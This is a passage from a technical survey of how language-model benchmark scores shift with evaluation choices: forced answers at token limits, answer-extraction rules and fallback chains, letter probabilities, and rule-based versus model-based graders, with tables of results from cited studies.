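A request for speed worked better. Carlon and colleagues compared eight instructions with the ordinary prompt on 500 MMLU-Pro questions, with eight runs per question. The most effective was "Use a very concise reasoning strategy. Prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly." It cut the median length from 1,083 tokens to 679 and raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%, a gain of 3.8 points (95% interval 2.1 to 5.6). An instruction containing an irrelevant number changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. At 2,048 tokens, the request for speed added 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

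Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, as the share of runs finished by 512 tokens rose from 20.3% to 36.4%. But among the 2,476 pairs in which neither run had finished, the concise runs still scored 2.7 points higher when both answered under the ordinary prompt. Asking for concise reasoning therefore seems to have improved the unfinished reasoning too. Lower effort had not clearly done this for gpt-oss.

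The apparent size of the benefit depends heavily on how the evaluator counts unfinished runs. These are the scores at 512 tokens, with the last row calculated from the study's figures:

| Treatment of unfinished runs | Ordinary prompt | Request for a quick answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 18.2% | 31.9% | +13.8 |
| Forced | 59.7% | 63.5% | +3.8 |
| Dropped | 89.7% | 87.6% | −2.0 |

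Counting unfinished runs as wrong makes the request look more than three times as effective as it does when those runs are forced to answer, because every additional run that finishes gets a chance to score. Dropping unfinished runs makes the request look slightly harmful, because the additional finished runs probably include more of the harder questions, which lowers the average accuracy of finished runs.

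### When another model gives the answer

Wang and colleagues tested forced completion on seven newer reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7 Plus and gpt-oss-120b at high effort. They used five multiple-choice benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines, and two medical tests, MedQA and MedXpertQA. They collected one full response per model and question, then worked out what would have happened if the model had been stopped at earlier points.

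Averaged over the 35 combinations of model and benchmark, full runs scored 76.9%. Forcing an answer after 1,500 tokens of reasoning scored 71.7%, at 38% of the cost. Forcing an answer with no reasoning scored 53.4%, so the first 1,500 tokens produced most of the gain.

The researchers also had a different model, Jev, answer from the cut reasoning. Jev is a decision model, so it scores a fixed set of options without writing any text. It received the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of reasoning. This raised the average score to 75.8%, 1.1 points below the full runs. In the table, runs that finished within 1,500 tokens keep their own answers in both columns for cut reasoning.

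| Benchmark | Full run | Forced at 1,500 tokens | Jev reads the cut reasoning | Jev sees only the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 88.3% | 72.9% | 82.0% | 78.3% |
| SuperGPQA | 66.3% | 59.7% | 64.7% | 56.2% |
| MedQA | 95.1% | 94.1% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| MedXpertQA | 48.9% | 47.5% | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.1% | 84.3% | 87.4% | 84.5% |
| Average | 76.9% | 71.7% | 75.8% | 68.0% |

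Forcing an answer lowered the score by 15 points on GPQA Diamond but by only 1 point on MedQA, so a stopping point that barely affects the score on one benchmark can be far too early on another.

The 75.8% measures the combined ability of two models. On GPQA Diamond, Jev scored 78.3% from the question alone, more than the reasoning models scored when they had to answer after 1,500 tokens. Much of Jev's 82.0% may therefore come from its own knowledge. On MedXpertQA, where Jev alone scored 32.2%, the reasoning models contributed far more. The combined scores on MedXpertQA and MMLU-Pro are also higher than the full-run scores, so they don't measure what the reasoning models would have achieved by themselves.

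When Jev was given the end of finished reasoning, it chose the same option as the original model 99.1% of the time, so it was doing much the same job as an extractor. When the reasoning is unfinished, Jev has to help solve the problem. That might be fine for a developer building a cheaper system, but a leaderboard that listed 75.8% as the reasoning models' score would be crediting them with answers Jev helped produce.

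The amount of text each model read doesn't explain Jev's lead. On 6,500 responses cut at 1,500 tokens, Jev scored 65.0% and the original models scored 57.0% when both saw only about the last 1,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna also failed to match Jev when it read the same reasoning, raising the average to only 72.9% through one interface and 72.5% through another.

The method of forcing may account for part of the gap. Wang and colleagues had to use different request formats for different models. Jev's lead over forced answers was 4.1 points across all seven models and 2.9 points across the five that supported the stricter format. The two groups contain different models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the format's effect, but they acknowledge that another way of forcing might have worked better.

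### When forcing corrects a score and when it lowers one

Forcing an answer can only raise the score of a response that has reached the token limit and would otherwise score zero. If the model still has tokens left, forcing replaces the answer it would have reached with an earlier one, which is usually less accurate.

Nguyen and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, before any pruning, show both cases. They ran the model four times on AIME 2025 with a limit of 16,384 tokens and forced answers at three points:

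| Procedure | Score on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| No forcing | 54.2% |
| Forced at 4,096 tokens | 25.0% |
| Forced at 8,192 tokens | 44.2% |
| Forced at 16,384 tokens | 55.0% |

Forcing an answer at 4,096 tokens cut the score by more than half, because many solutions needed more reasoning than that. Forcing an answer at the full limit affected only the 15 of 120 responses that had not finished, and it added one correct answer. When the researchers instead raised the limit to 65,536 tokens, all 15 finished, but only two were correct. The model had failed to solve most of these problems, so neither forcing an answer nor raising the limit helped much.

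Forcing an answer helps much more when a model has found the answer but can't stop. With 70% of its weights removed, the 7B model scored 21.9% on difficult MATH-500 problems, and forcing answers at 8,192 tokens raised this to 43.3%. The version with 60% of its weights removed suggests a possible reason. In 41% of its unfinished responses, the model had already stated the correct answer, typically about 13% of the way through, and then kept rechecking or repeating itself. Raising the token limit doesn't help a model stuck in a loop. On AIME 2025, quadrupling the limit recovered none of the unfinished responses from models with 70% of their weights removed.

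A few responses from stronger models also fail to end properly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 68 of 15,377 full runs never produced a valid answer and counted as wrong. Forcing answers at 32,000 tokens gave an average score of 77.2%, compared with 76.9% for full runs, probably because it got correct answers from some of these failed runs.

Forcing an answer therefore corrects a score when the evaluator does it only after a response has reached a generous limit or when the model is repeating itself. It lowers a score when the evaluator does it to save tokens while the model is still making progress. A lower effort setting may be a better way to save money. In Wang and colleagues' tests on four smaller sets of questions, GPT-6 Luna at low effort cost less than any of the seven reasoning models paired with Jev at 1,500 tokens, and it was at least as accurate in 18 of 28 comparisons.

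On multiple-choice tests, a forced score also needs to be compared with the model's score when it answers without reasoning. Qwen3-14B scored 42.4% on GPQA Diamond when forced to answer after 512 tokens of reasoning, only 5 points more than the 37.4% it scored with no reasoning. The gain can look much larger when the forced score is compared with the 1.0% the model gets if unfinished runs count as wrong.

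## Rules for extracting the final answer

When an evaluator forces an answer, it appears at a known place in the text, but when the model finishes the response by itself, the answer can be anywhere. A reasoning model may also state one answer and later revise it. Extractors handle this differently, so two of them can return different answers from the same response.

### One response, seven extractors

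Here is an invented multiple-choice question. A baker buys 5 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 6 eggs. How many are left: (A) 54, (B) 60, (C) 66 or (D) 72? Suppose a model writes:

> 5 × 12 = 60, so the answer is B. Wait, 6 eggs broke, and 60 − 6 = 54. The baker has \boxed{54} eggs left. Option C would be right only if someone had given the baker 6 more.

A human reader can see that the model settled on 54, which is option A. Most of the common extractors miss it:

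| Extractor | Returns | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase: the letter after "the answer is" | B | It found the answer the model later corrected |
| Last box: the contents of the last `\boxed{}` | 54 | The value is right, but it doesn't match a key of "A" |
| Last number | 6 | It took a number from the closing remark |
| Last letter: the last A, B, C or D standing alone | C | It took an option the model had rejected |
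| Instructed field: the letter after "Answer:" on the last line | Nothing | The model didn't use the requested format |
| Fallback chain: the fixed phrase, then the last letter | B | The phrase matched, so the chain stopped there |
| A second model, given the question and the response | A | It read the response correctly, though it might not always |

Narrow rules, such as those that look for a fixed phrase or a field the model was told to fill in, tend to return nothing when a model words its answer differently. Rules that take the last number or letter nearly always return something, even from text that contains no answer. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, their audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One of the benchmarks, SecEval, allowed only five output tokens, but the service running GPT-5.4 required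 a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The extractor searched the error messages for answer letters, and enough matched the key by accident to give GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

MMLU-Pro's own extractor has a similar weakness. When its other rules fail, the extractor takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J as the answer (*ABCD*, 2026). This letter can be the word "I", so a response ending "I am not sure" would count as a choice of option I. *ABCD* replaces this step with a search for the full text of an option.

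Rules also differ in which match they use when a response contains several. The extractor for SECURE, another cybersecurity benchmark, takes the first answer letter in the response. Primus-Merged, a cybersecurity model with 8 billion parameters, wrote explanations instead of bare letters, and its score was 48 points away from those of comparable models. Taking the last match works better when a model corrects itself, but it can pick up a closing remark, as in the egg example. Berriche and colleagues also compared two rules on a task that requires a code describing how severe a software flaw is. One rule takes the code from the last line, where the model is instructed to put it, while the benchmark's extractor takes the last code anywhere in the response. The two rules disagreed on 30.4% of the responses in which at least one found a code.

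### Fallback chains

Many harnesses try narrow rules first and use lenient ones only if the narrow rules find nothing. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, counted how often each step in such a sequence supplied the answer. They collected 64 responses to each GSM8K question from three open-weight models, none of them a long-reasoning model. The prompt asked for the answer after four hash signs, as in GSM8K's own solutions.

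| Model | After `####` | In `\boxed{}` | After "the answer is" | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-RLVR | 99.9% | <0.1% | – | <0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 84.9% | 14.7% | – | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | <0.1% | 22.0% | 76.3% |

Llama almost never used the requested marker. An extractor that accepted only that marker would have scored it at about 1%, while the full chain scored it at about 78%. Tülu would have scored the same either way.

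Answers from the last step of the extraction chain, which takes the last number, were less accurate. For Qwen, 72.1% of them were correct, compared with 90.6% of the answers found after the marker. The last-number rule may sometimes have picked the wrong number, or responses that ignored the format may have been wrong more often anyway.

On the MATH benchmark, Qian and He accepted only boxed answers. Llama left out the box in 27.7% of its responses, Tülu in 4.9% and Qwen in 2.6%, and all of these scored zero. Some had probably hit the 1,024-token limit. In another experiment, the researchers added "Final answer:" and an opened box after the reasoning, so the model only had to fill in the box. With up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, only about 1% of Llama's answers were then unreadable to the extractor.

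How often a rule fails also depends on the benchmark. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists the share of responses in which search patterns found no answer. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, an open-weight model, the share was 0.1% on easy science questions, 12.3% on MMLU-Pro and 21.2% on GPQA. Larger models didn't always have lower failure rates, since the share on GPQA was only 4.9% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Failure rates were higher still on mathematics problems without answer options, where the rates for EuroLLM 9B ranged from 16% to 63%.

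A chain of extraction rules that works for most models can still miss many answers from another. In *ABCD*'s tests on MMLU-Pro, the first rule in the chain found an answer in over 95% of responses from most models, but in only about 70% to 80% of responses from two DeepSeek models.

When every extraction step fails, most harnesses count the missing answer as wrong. *ABCD* picks an option at random, which gives partial credit for guessing. A third approach is to leave the question out of the average, which can badly distort the score. Berriche and colleagues found that one task in CTI-Bench, a test on cyber threats, does this. The task's extractor could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, so its official score was 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong would have made it 0.2%. With a standardized prompt and a better extractor, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

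### Scoring the same outputs again

To measure the effect of the extractor alone, Verma ran Qwen3-8B once on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, with a limit of 512 tokens, and scored the stored outputs with three rules:

| Rule | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after `####` | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Loose phrase rule | 720 | 54.59% |

The marker rule gave 33 fewer correct answers than the last-number rule. In some responses, the model kept writing after the marker or gave its final value later in the text.

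The loose rule searched for "answer is", "final answer" or an equals sign near the end, and took the last number only if it found none of these. It often returned an intermediate result. For example, if a response works out 3 × 4 = 12 on the way to an answer of 36, a pattern built around equals signs can stop at 12. The last number must have been correct in at least 472 responses where the loose rule returned something else, so making a rule more lenient doesn't always raise the score.

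The last-number rule had the highest score but isn't necessarily the most accurate, because it can credit a response whose last number happens to match the key. Verma didn't compare the rules with a human reading. The result also depends on how this model ends its responses. When Jo and colleagues tested five reasoning models on GSM8K, the same Qwen3-8B scored 19.3% under lm-evaluation-harness's flexible rule for the benchmark and 91.9% under a broad phrase rule. R1-Qwen3-8B, a DeepSeek model of the same size, scored 85.1% and 83.4% under the same two rules.

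Differences this large are not typical. In the cybersecurity audit, which included newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the choice of extractor affected eight of the ten models, with a median effect of 1.3 points. The largest effect was 79.7 points, for Primus-Merged on RedSage-Bench, which reports several scores for the same responses without naming one as official. The model scored 0.3% when the whole response had to match the key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. It presumably gave the answer letter first and then kept writing.

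### Rankings that change with the rule

An extractor can suit one model's way of writing better than another's, and then it changes the order of the models as well as their scores. Jo and colleagues showed this on MMLU with three Qwen3 models and two DeepSeek-R1 models, using five rules:

- **Strict match** takes the text after "The answer is" or a close variant. As printed in the paper, the pattern requires a capital T, so it would miss "Therefore, the answer is C".
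- **Flexible extract** takes a letter in brackets, such as (C), near the end.
- **Instructed format** adds a request to the prompt for a field such as "answer": "C", then searches for that field.
- **Answer-is-correct** accepts many more phrases, including "C is the correct answer".
- **Last extract** takes the last A, B, C or D that stands alone.

The rules gave different results on one response from Qwen3-32B, in which the model typeset its final answer and gave the text of an option instead of its letter. Strict match found nothing. Answer-is-correct missed the typeset answer and took one from the middle of the reasoning. Instructed format returned the option's text, which didn't match the key. Last extract returned "C", a unit of measurement in the option, much like the "V" in the earlier electronvolts example. Only flexible extract returned the correct letter.

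The order of the three Qwen3 models depended on the rule:

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict match | 8B | 32B | 14B |
| Flexible extract | 8B | 14B | 32B |
| Answer-is-correct | 14B | 32B | 8B |

The models' real abilities were close, so their order was easy to change. With the best rule for each, the 14B model scored 83.8% and the other two scored 82.1%. The two DeepSeek models were much further apart, but their order also changed between some of the rules.

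The same rules did worse on MMLU-Pro. Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% with strict match, 68.4% with answer-is-correct and 72.1% with the harness's own rule for that benchmark. Flexible extract gave all three Qwen3 models almost exactly 47%. Nearly identical scores for models of such different sizes suggest that the rule itself limited the scores. As printed, the rule accepts only the letters A to D, but MMLU-Pro has up to ten options, so it would have missed many correct answers unless Jo and colleagues extended it.

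### Asking the model for its answer again

Jo and colleagues propose Answer Regeneration, a method that needs no elaborate rules. After the model responds, the evaluator sends it the original question, its full response and the word "Answer:", with thinking mode turned off. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. For other questions, the model writes a short answer that a simple rule can extract.

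In the egg example, the model's input would include its own correction and the list of options, so it could convert 54 to A. The method can also handle questions about which option is *not* correct, where a phrase rule may match a statement that some other option is correct.

On MMLU, Answer Regeneration scored 1.2 to 5.0 points higher than the best rule for each model. It also ranked the Qwen3 models by size, with the 32B model first. Jo and colleagues take this ranking as a sign that the method is more accurate, but it is weak evidence because a method that let the model answer the question again would also favor larger models.

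The main objection to the method is that the second request may produce a new answer instead of reporting the old one. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that some regenerated answers differ from the one stated in the response. If the new answer is better, the model gets credit for something it didn't write the first time.

Their human check addresses only part of this objection. They took 300 responses on which the best rule and Answer Regeneration disagreed, and labeled by hand the answer each response gave. Regeneration matched the human label far more often than the rule did. However, the reported results leave out responses that gave no definite answer or several letters, which are the cases where regeneration is most likely to produce a new answer. The results were weaker in a similar check on GSM8K, where regeneration was correct in 16.3% of the disagreements and the rule in 6.1%. Neither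 was correct in the rest.

Better evidence comes from a test in which other models read the reasoning and supplied the final answer. The table shows the MMLU scores for the same reasoning when different models read it.

| Model that reasoned | Best rule | Answer from the same model | Answer from Qwen3-0.6B | Answer from Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 87.1% |
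| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% | 82.3% | 83.7% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.8% | 68.8% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 82.6% |

Qwen3-0.6B is far too small to score 86% on MMLU by itself. R1-Llama-8B, more than ten times larger, scored only 53.0% without reasoning. The small model must have gotten nearly all of its answers from Qwen3-32B's reasoning, and it still retained 4.2 of the 5.0 points gained over the best rule. This suggests most of the gain came from extracting answers more accurately from the reasoning.

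By contrast, R1-Llama-8B's score rose by another 3.3 points when Qwen3-32B supplied the answers. A stronger model may be better at following untidy reasoning, but it may also be correcting mistakes. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for reasoning and answering, which at least prevents a model from getting credit for another model's knowledge.

Unfinished responses complicate the comparison further. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, between 2.8% and 6.8% of responses stopped before the model had finished reasoning. For these, Answer Regeneration is a forced completion, because there may be no final answer to extract. The phrase rules often returned nothing from them. The single-letter rules usually returned an answer, but it was wrong more than half the time. Unfinished responses could account for at most 1.8 points of Qwen3-32B's 5.0-point gain. For each of the other four models,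 they could account for the whole gain, although they probably didn't.

On GSM8K, Answer Regeneration gave the highest score for four of the five models. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which scored 91.9% with the broad phrase rule and 91.1% with regeneration. Regeneration also costs more money because it needs an extra request, in which the model processes its whole response again.

### A second model as the extractor

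An evaluator can instead give the response to a separate model and ask which answer the response contains. Molfese and colleagues compared this approach with simpler ones by having four people read 1,000 MMLU-Redux responses. The readers recorded the letter each response gave, or "no valid answer" if it gave none, contradicted itself or gave a letter that didn't match the option it named. The comparison included two models trained to extract answers, both versions of xFinder.

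The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two readers agree on a share *p* of responses and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). The table shows kappa multiplied by 100.

| Extractor | Question only | Reason first | Fixed format | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
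| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8B | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 0.5B | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

When prompts set a fixed answer format or included worked examples, search patterns extracted answers almost as well as xFinder, a trained model, and took much less compute. When the models reasoned before answering, xFinder was clearly better than the patterns but still about 7 points below a human reader. The tested models were small and limited to 512 tokens, so answers could be even harder to extract from the long responses of reasoning models.

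Most of xFinder's disagreements with the human readers came from responses that had no valid answer. In one, the model wrote that most Venus figurines come from Europe, then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". The readers treated this as a contradiction, while xFinder accepted a letter. Many harnesses would also accept the B because the model wrote it last, so the evaluator must decide in advance how to treat such cases.

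Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses whose final answer contradicted the reasoning and 1,000 whose reasoning supported several answers. The larger xFinder model marked only 1.9% of the first set and 10.9% of the second as invalid. The smaller model marked less than 1% of each set as invalid.

An extractor model may also solve the question itself. When the researchers gave xFinder ambiguous responses that chose no option, the larger version still returned a letter for 15% to 59% of the MMLU-Redux questions, depending on the wording. Between 68% and 75% of those letters were correct, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it was using its own knowledge. The smaller version returned a letter for up to 96.9% of the questions, but only 23% to 29% of its letters were correct. The larger model would tend to inflate a score by answering for the model under test, while the smaller one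 would mostly add guesses.

Rules and extractor models disagree more when a response has to contain several answers. *R-HORIZON* (2025) links mathematics problems so that each one needs the result of the one before, then asks for all the answers in numbered boxes. The table shows how often a rule that reads the boxes agreed with GPT-4.1 on MATH-500 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Problems per prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
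|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 96.83% | 96.41% | 93.77% | 91.04% |

The researchers attribute the fall to models failing to follow the format, and used GPT-4.1 for their main results. Agreement rates can't show which extractor was right when the two differed. But the trend means a rule tested on single problems may need retesting on longer tasks.

Some evaluators extract answers with both search patterns and a language model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a procedure for multiple-choice tests that first applies five search patterns and a fallback. It then sends the question and response to GPT-4o mini, with an output limit of four tokens to discourage anything longer than a letter. The search result is used only if GPT-4o mini returns nothing. Responses on which the two methods disagree are good candidates for human review.

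### Comparing letter probabilities

Evaluators can record the answer letter to which the model gives the highest probability, instead of reading its response. This always produces a valid letter, even when the model was not about to write one. For example, after a chat template's markers, a reasoning model might give a probability of 90% to "Okay", the start of its reasoning, and only 0.1% to the four letters combined. The evaluator would still record the most probable of the four letters, though it is almost no evidence of how the model would answer the question.

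This kind of mismatch produced the 21.1% that Qwen3-14B scored on MMLU in Verma's test, described earlier. Using letter probabilities was not the problem, since with a plain-text prompt and five worked examples they gave the same model 75.8%, close to the 75.2% it scored with five examples and written answers. An evaluator can detect the mismatch by adding up the letters' probabilities. If the total is close to zero, the model was about to write something other than an answer letter.

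Scoring a model by its letter probabilities can give a higher or lower score than extracting its written answers. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% with letter probabilities and 45.7% when search patterns extracted its written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%, respectively. Berriche and colleagues found a difference for eight of their ten models, with a median of 2.8 points.

Even at the right position, the most probable letter isn't always the answer the model would write. Molfese and colleagues compared extraction methods with human readers and found that letter probabilities agreed with the readers least when the prompt contained only the question. The model had to choose a letter immediately, but in its written response it could explain first and reach a different conclusion. Answer Regeneration avoids this by comparing the letters' probabilities after the reasoning.

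## Judging whether an extracted answer is correct

Once the extractor has found an answer, the grader has to check whether it matches the key, which may be written differently. If the key is `\frac{1}{2}`, the code for a typeset fraction, a model might correctly answer 1/2, 0.5 or 50%.

Rule-based graders compare answers in three main ways. String matching compares the characters, usually after removing spaces and formatting. Numerical comparison converts both answers to decimals and allows them to differ slightly. Symbolic comparison uses algebra to check whether two expressions are equal.

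| Key | Model's answer | String matching | Numerical comparison | Symbolic comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | 1/2 or 0.5 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | 50% | Rejects | Needs a percentage rule | Needs a percentage rule |
| `\frac{1}{3}` | 0.333333 | Rejects | Accepts | Needs a rounding rule |
| (x − 1)² | x² − 2x + 1 | Rejects | Can't compare | Accepts |
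| {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | Rejects | Can't compare | Accepts |
| 1 < x < 2 | (1, 2) | Rejects | Can't compare | Needs an interval rule |
| 180 minutes | 3 hours | Rejects | Needs a unit rule | Needs a unit rule |

The extra rules can also cause mistakes. If a question asks for a percentage and the answer key is 50, a rule that turns 50% into 0.5 will reject a correct answer. A grader that deletes units will treat 10 cm and 10 m as equal.

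### How Math-Verify compares expressions

Math-Verify is a widely used symbolic checker from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. The documentation, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, describes three steps:

1. **Extraction.** The program finds the answer with a fallback chain of patterns.
2. **Parsing.** It repairs common typing errors, removes units, and converts the answer into an expression that SymPy, an algebra library, can work with.
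3. **Comparison.** It tries simple checks first, such as whether the two texts are the same. It compares numbers to a set precision. For other expressions, it subtracts one from the other and simplifies. For example, (x − 1)² − (x² − 2x + 1) simplifies to 0, so the two are equal. It compares sets element by element and intervals by their endpoints.

Math-Verify accepts the interval (1, 2) when the key is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but by default it rejects the inequality when the key is the interval. Without this default, a model asked to solve an inequality could get credit for copying it from the question.

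Math-Verify can still miss simple matches. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) shows it rejecting `\dfrac{1}{4}` when the key was `\frac{1}{4}`, which is the same fraction in a different type size. The cause may have been missing math delimiters, the symbols that mark where typeset mathematics begins and ends. Math-Verify needs them to recognize LaTeX.

### Re-scoring the Open LLM Leaderboard

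In February 2025, Hugging Face used Math-Verify to re-score all 3,751 models on its Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's mathematics test contained 1,324 of the hardest problems in MATH. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the average score on this test rose by 4.66 points, or 61 problems. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models. The top 20 in mathematics changed completely, and Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead. On the overall leaderboard, which combines several tests, the top four stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

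Better extraction produced part of this gain. The old grader required a fixed closing sentence, so it missed DeepSeek's boxed answers. It also made comparison errors, such as rejecting 0.333333 as a match for 1/3 and "k = 1" as a match for 1. Hugging Face doesn't report how much each problem contributed.

The blog post *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to isolating the comparison step. It scored the same MATH-500 responses with string matching after some clean-up and with Math-Verify, both of which could find boxed answers. Qwen3-8B scored 78.2% with string matching and 96.4% with Math-Verify, and Qwen3-14B scored 71.7% and 94.5%.

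The post attributes these gains of 18 and 23 points to symbolic comparison, but Math-Verify also extracts answers differently. Switching to Math-Verify still added 1.3 to 3.3 points on AIME, where answers are whole numbers and seldom need symbolic comparison. Extraction may therefore explain a few points of the MATH-500 gain, and symbolic comparison may explain most of the rest.

### How often rules make mistakes

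A grader can err by rejecting a correct answer (a miss) or accepting a wrong one (a false accept). Most errors by rule-based graders are misses. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three such graders, including Math-Verify, on answers to problems from four mathematics collections. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000 (kappa of 0.93).

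More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules missed 14% of correct answers on average and up to 22% on the hardest collection. On general science questions, Math-Verify missed 53%. It also missed more correct answers from stronger models, averaging 8% for two DeepSeek reasoning models, well above the rate for two weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve more complex problems, whose answers the rules often misjudge.

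*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested graders on correct answers rewritten in ways that couldn't change their meaning, so every rejection was a mistake and no human labels were needed. Four rule-based graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were designed to handle. The two lowest rates came from the Math-Verify library, which accepted 79.9% when set to read only typeset mathematics and 53.8% when set to read only plain expressions. These two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation, such as a period after the answer, caused 93% of the failures in the typeset-only setting.

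Models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often, so these are not miss rates for real responses. Hugging Face's documentation also describes a default that uses both settings together, which would probably do better than either alone. But the results show that naming the library is not enough to tell readers how an evaluator graded the answers.

Xin also found that one grader accepted some wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. When the key was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000, but it accepted none when the key was smaller. AIME answers are at most 999, so this fault couldn't affect them, but it could affect a word problem about a large sum of money.

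### Language models as graders

A model grader usually receives the question, the answer key and either the extracted answer or the whole response, then marks the answer correct or incorrect. It can match "NaCl" to "sodium chloride" without a special rule. Researchers validate these graders by comparing their verdicts with human labels.

In *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 3,989 responses from the reasoning model QwQ-32B to questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and marked 45% as correct. The table shows how four graders did when they saw the whole response. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

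| Grader | Verdicts that were right | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C, trained for grading | 91.0% | 15.2% | About 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.5% | 6.3% | About 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 84.1% | 8.5% | About 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 85.3% | 16.4% | About 13% |

The trained grader was right most often. It rejected more correct answers than the two smaller general models, but they accepted far more wrong ones. Error rates also varied by subject. xVerify-9B-C rejected 46% of correct mathematics answers but only 6% of correct chemistry answers, so a grader validated in one subject may be unreliable in another.

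Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found the same general pattern: answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and model graders mostly err by accepting wrong ones. In one study they cite, a rule-based checker on MATH-500 missed 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model grader missed 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Exceptions include a model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but missed 39.2% of correct ones.

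Model graders sometimes accept responses that are unfinished or have no mathematical content. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) graded 400 responses with both a strict symbolic checker and Qwen3-8B-Base. The symbolic checker accepted no wrong answers, but the model gave credit for unfinished work, which would inflate scores in tests with many long, incomplete solutions. Gupta and Joshi describe graders accepting responses that contained only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. False-accept rates on these responses averaged 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. A harness can prevent some of these errors by marking empty responses wrong before they reach the grader.

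Combining rule-based and model-based graders can reduce wrong rejections without adding many wrong acceptances. Huang and colleagues applied rules first and sent only the rejected answers to a model. This accepted about 3% more of the correct answers than rules alone, and more than 98% of accepted answers were correct.

### Answer matching

Model graders also allow multiple-choice questions to be asked without their options. In answer matching, the model sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then decides whether this answer means the same as the correct option. Chandak, Goel and colleagues argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) that this better measures what models can produce. Artificial Analysis scores HLE-Diamond in much the same way.

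One reason to remove the options is that they can give away the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%. This shows that the options contain usable clues, but not that the models under test rely on them.

The researchers then compared grading methods on free-form answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the hardest problems in MATH, treating Math-Verify's grades as correct. They used Scott's π to measure agreement, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa that equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

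| Method | Agreement with Math-Verify (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher, with the key | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher, with the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the key | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Giving the grader the answer key mattered more than its size, because comparing two answers is usually easier than solving the problem. The figure for multiple choice is low because the two formats measure different abilities, not because of grading errors in the usual sense. A model can recognize a correct answer that it couldn't produce.

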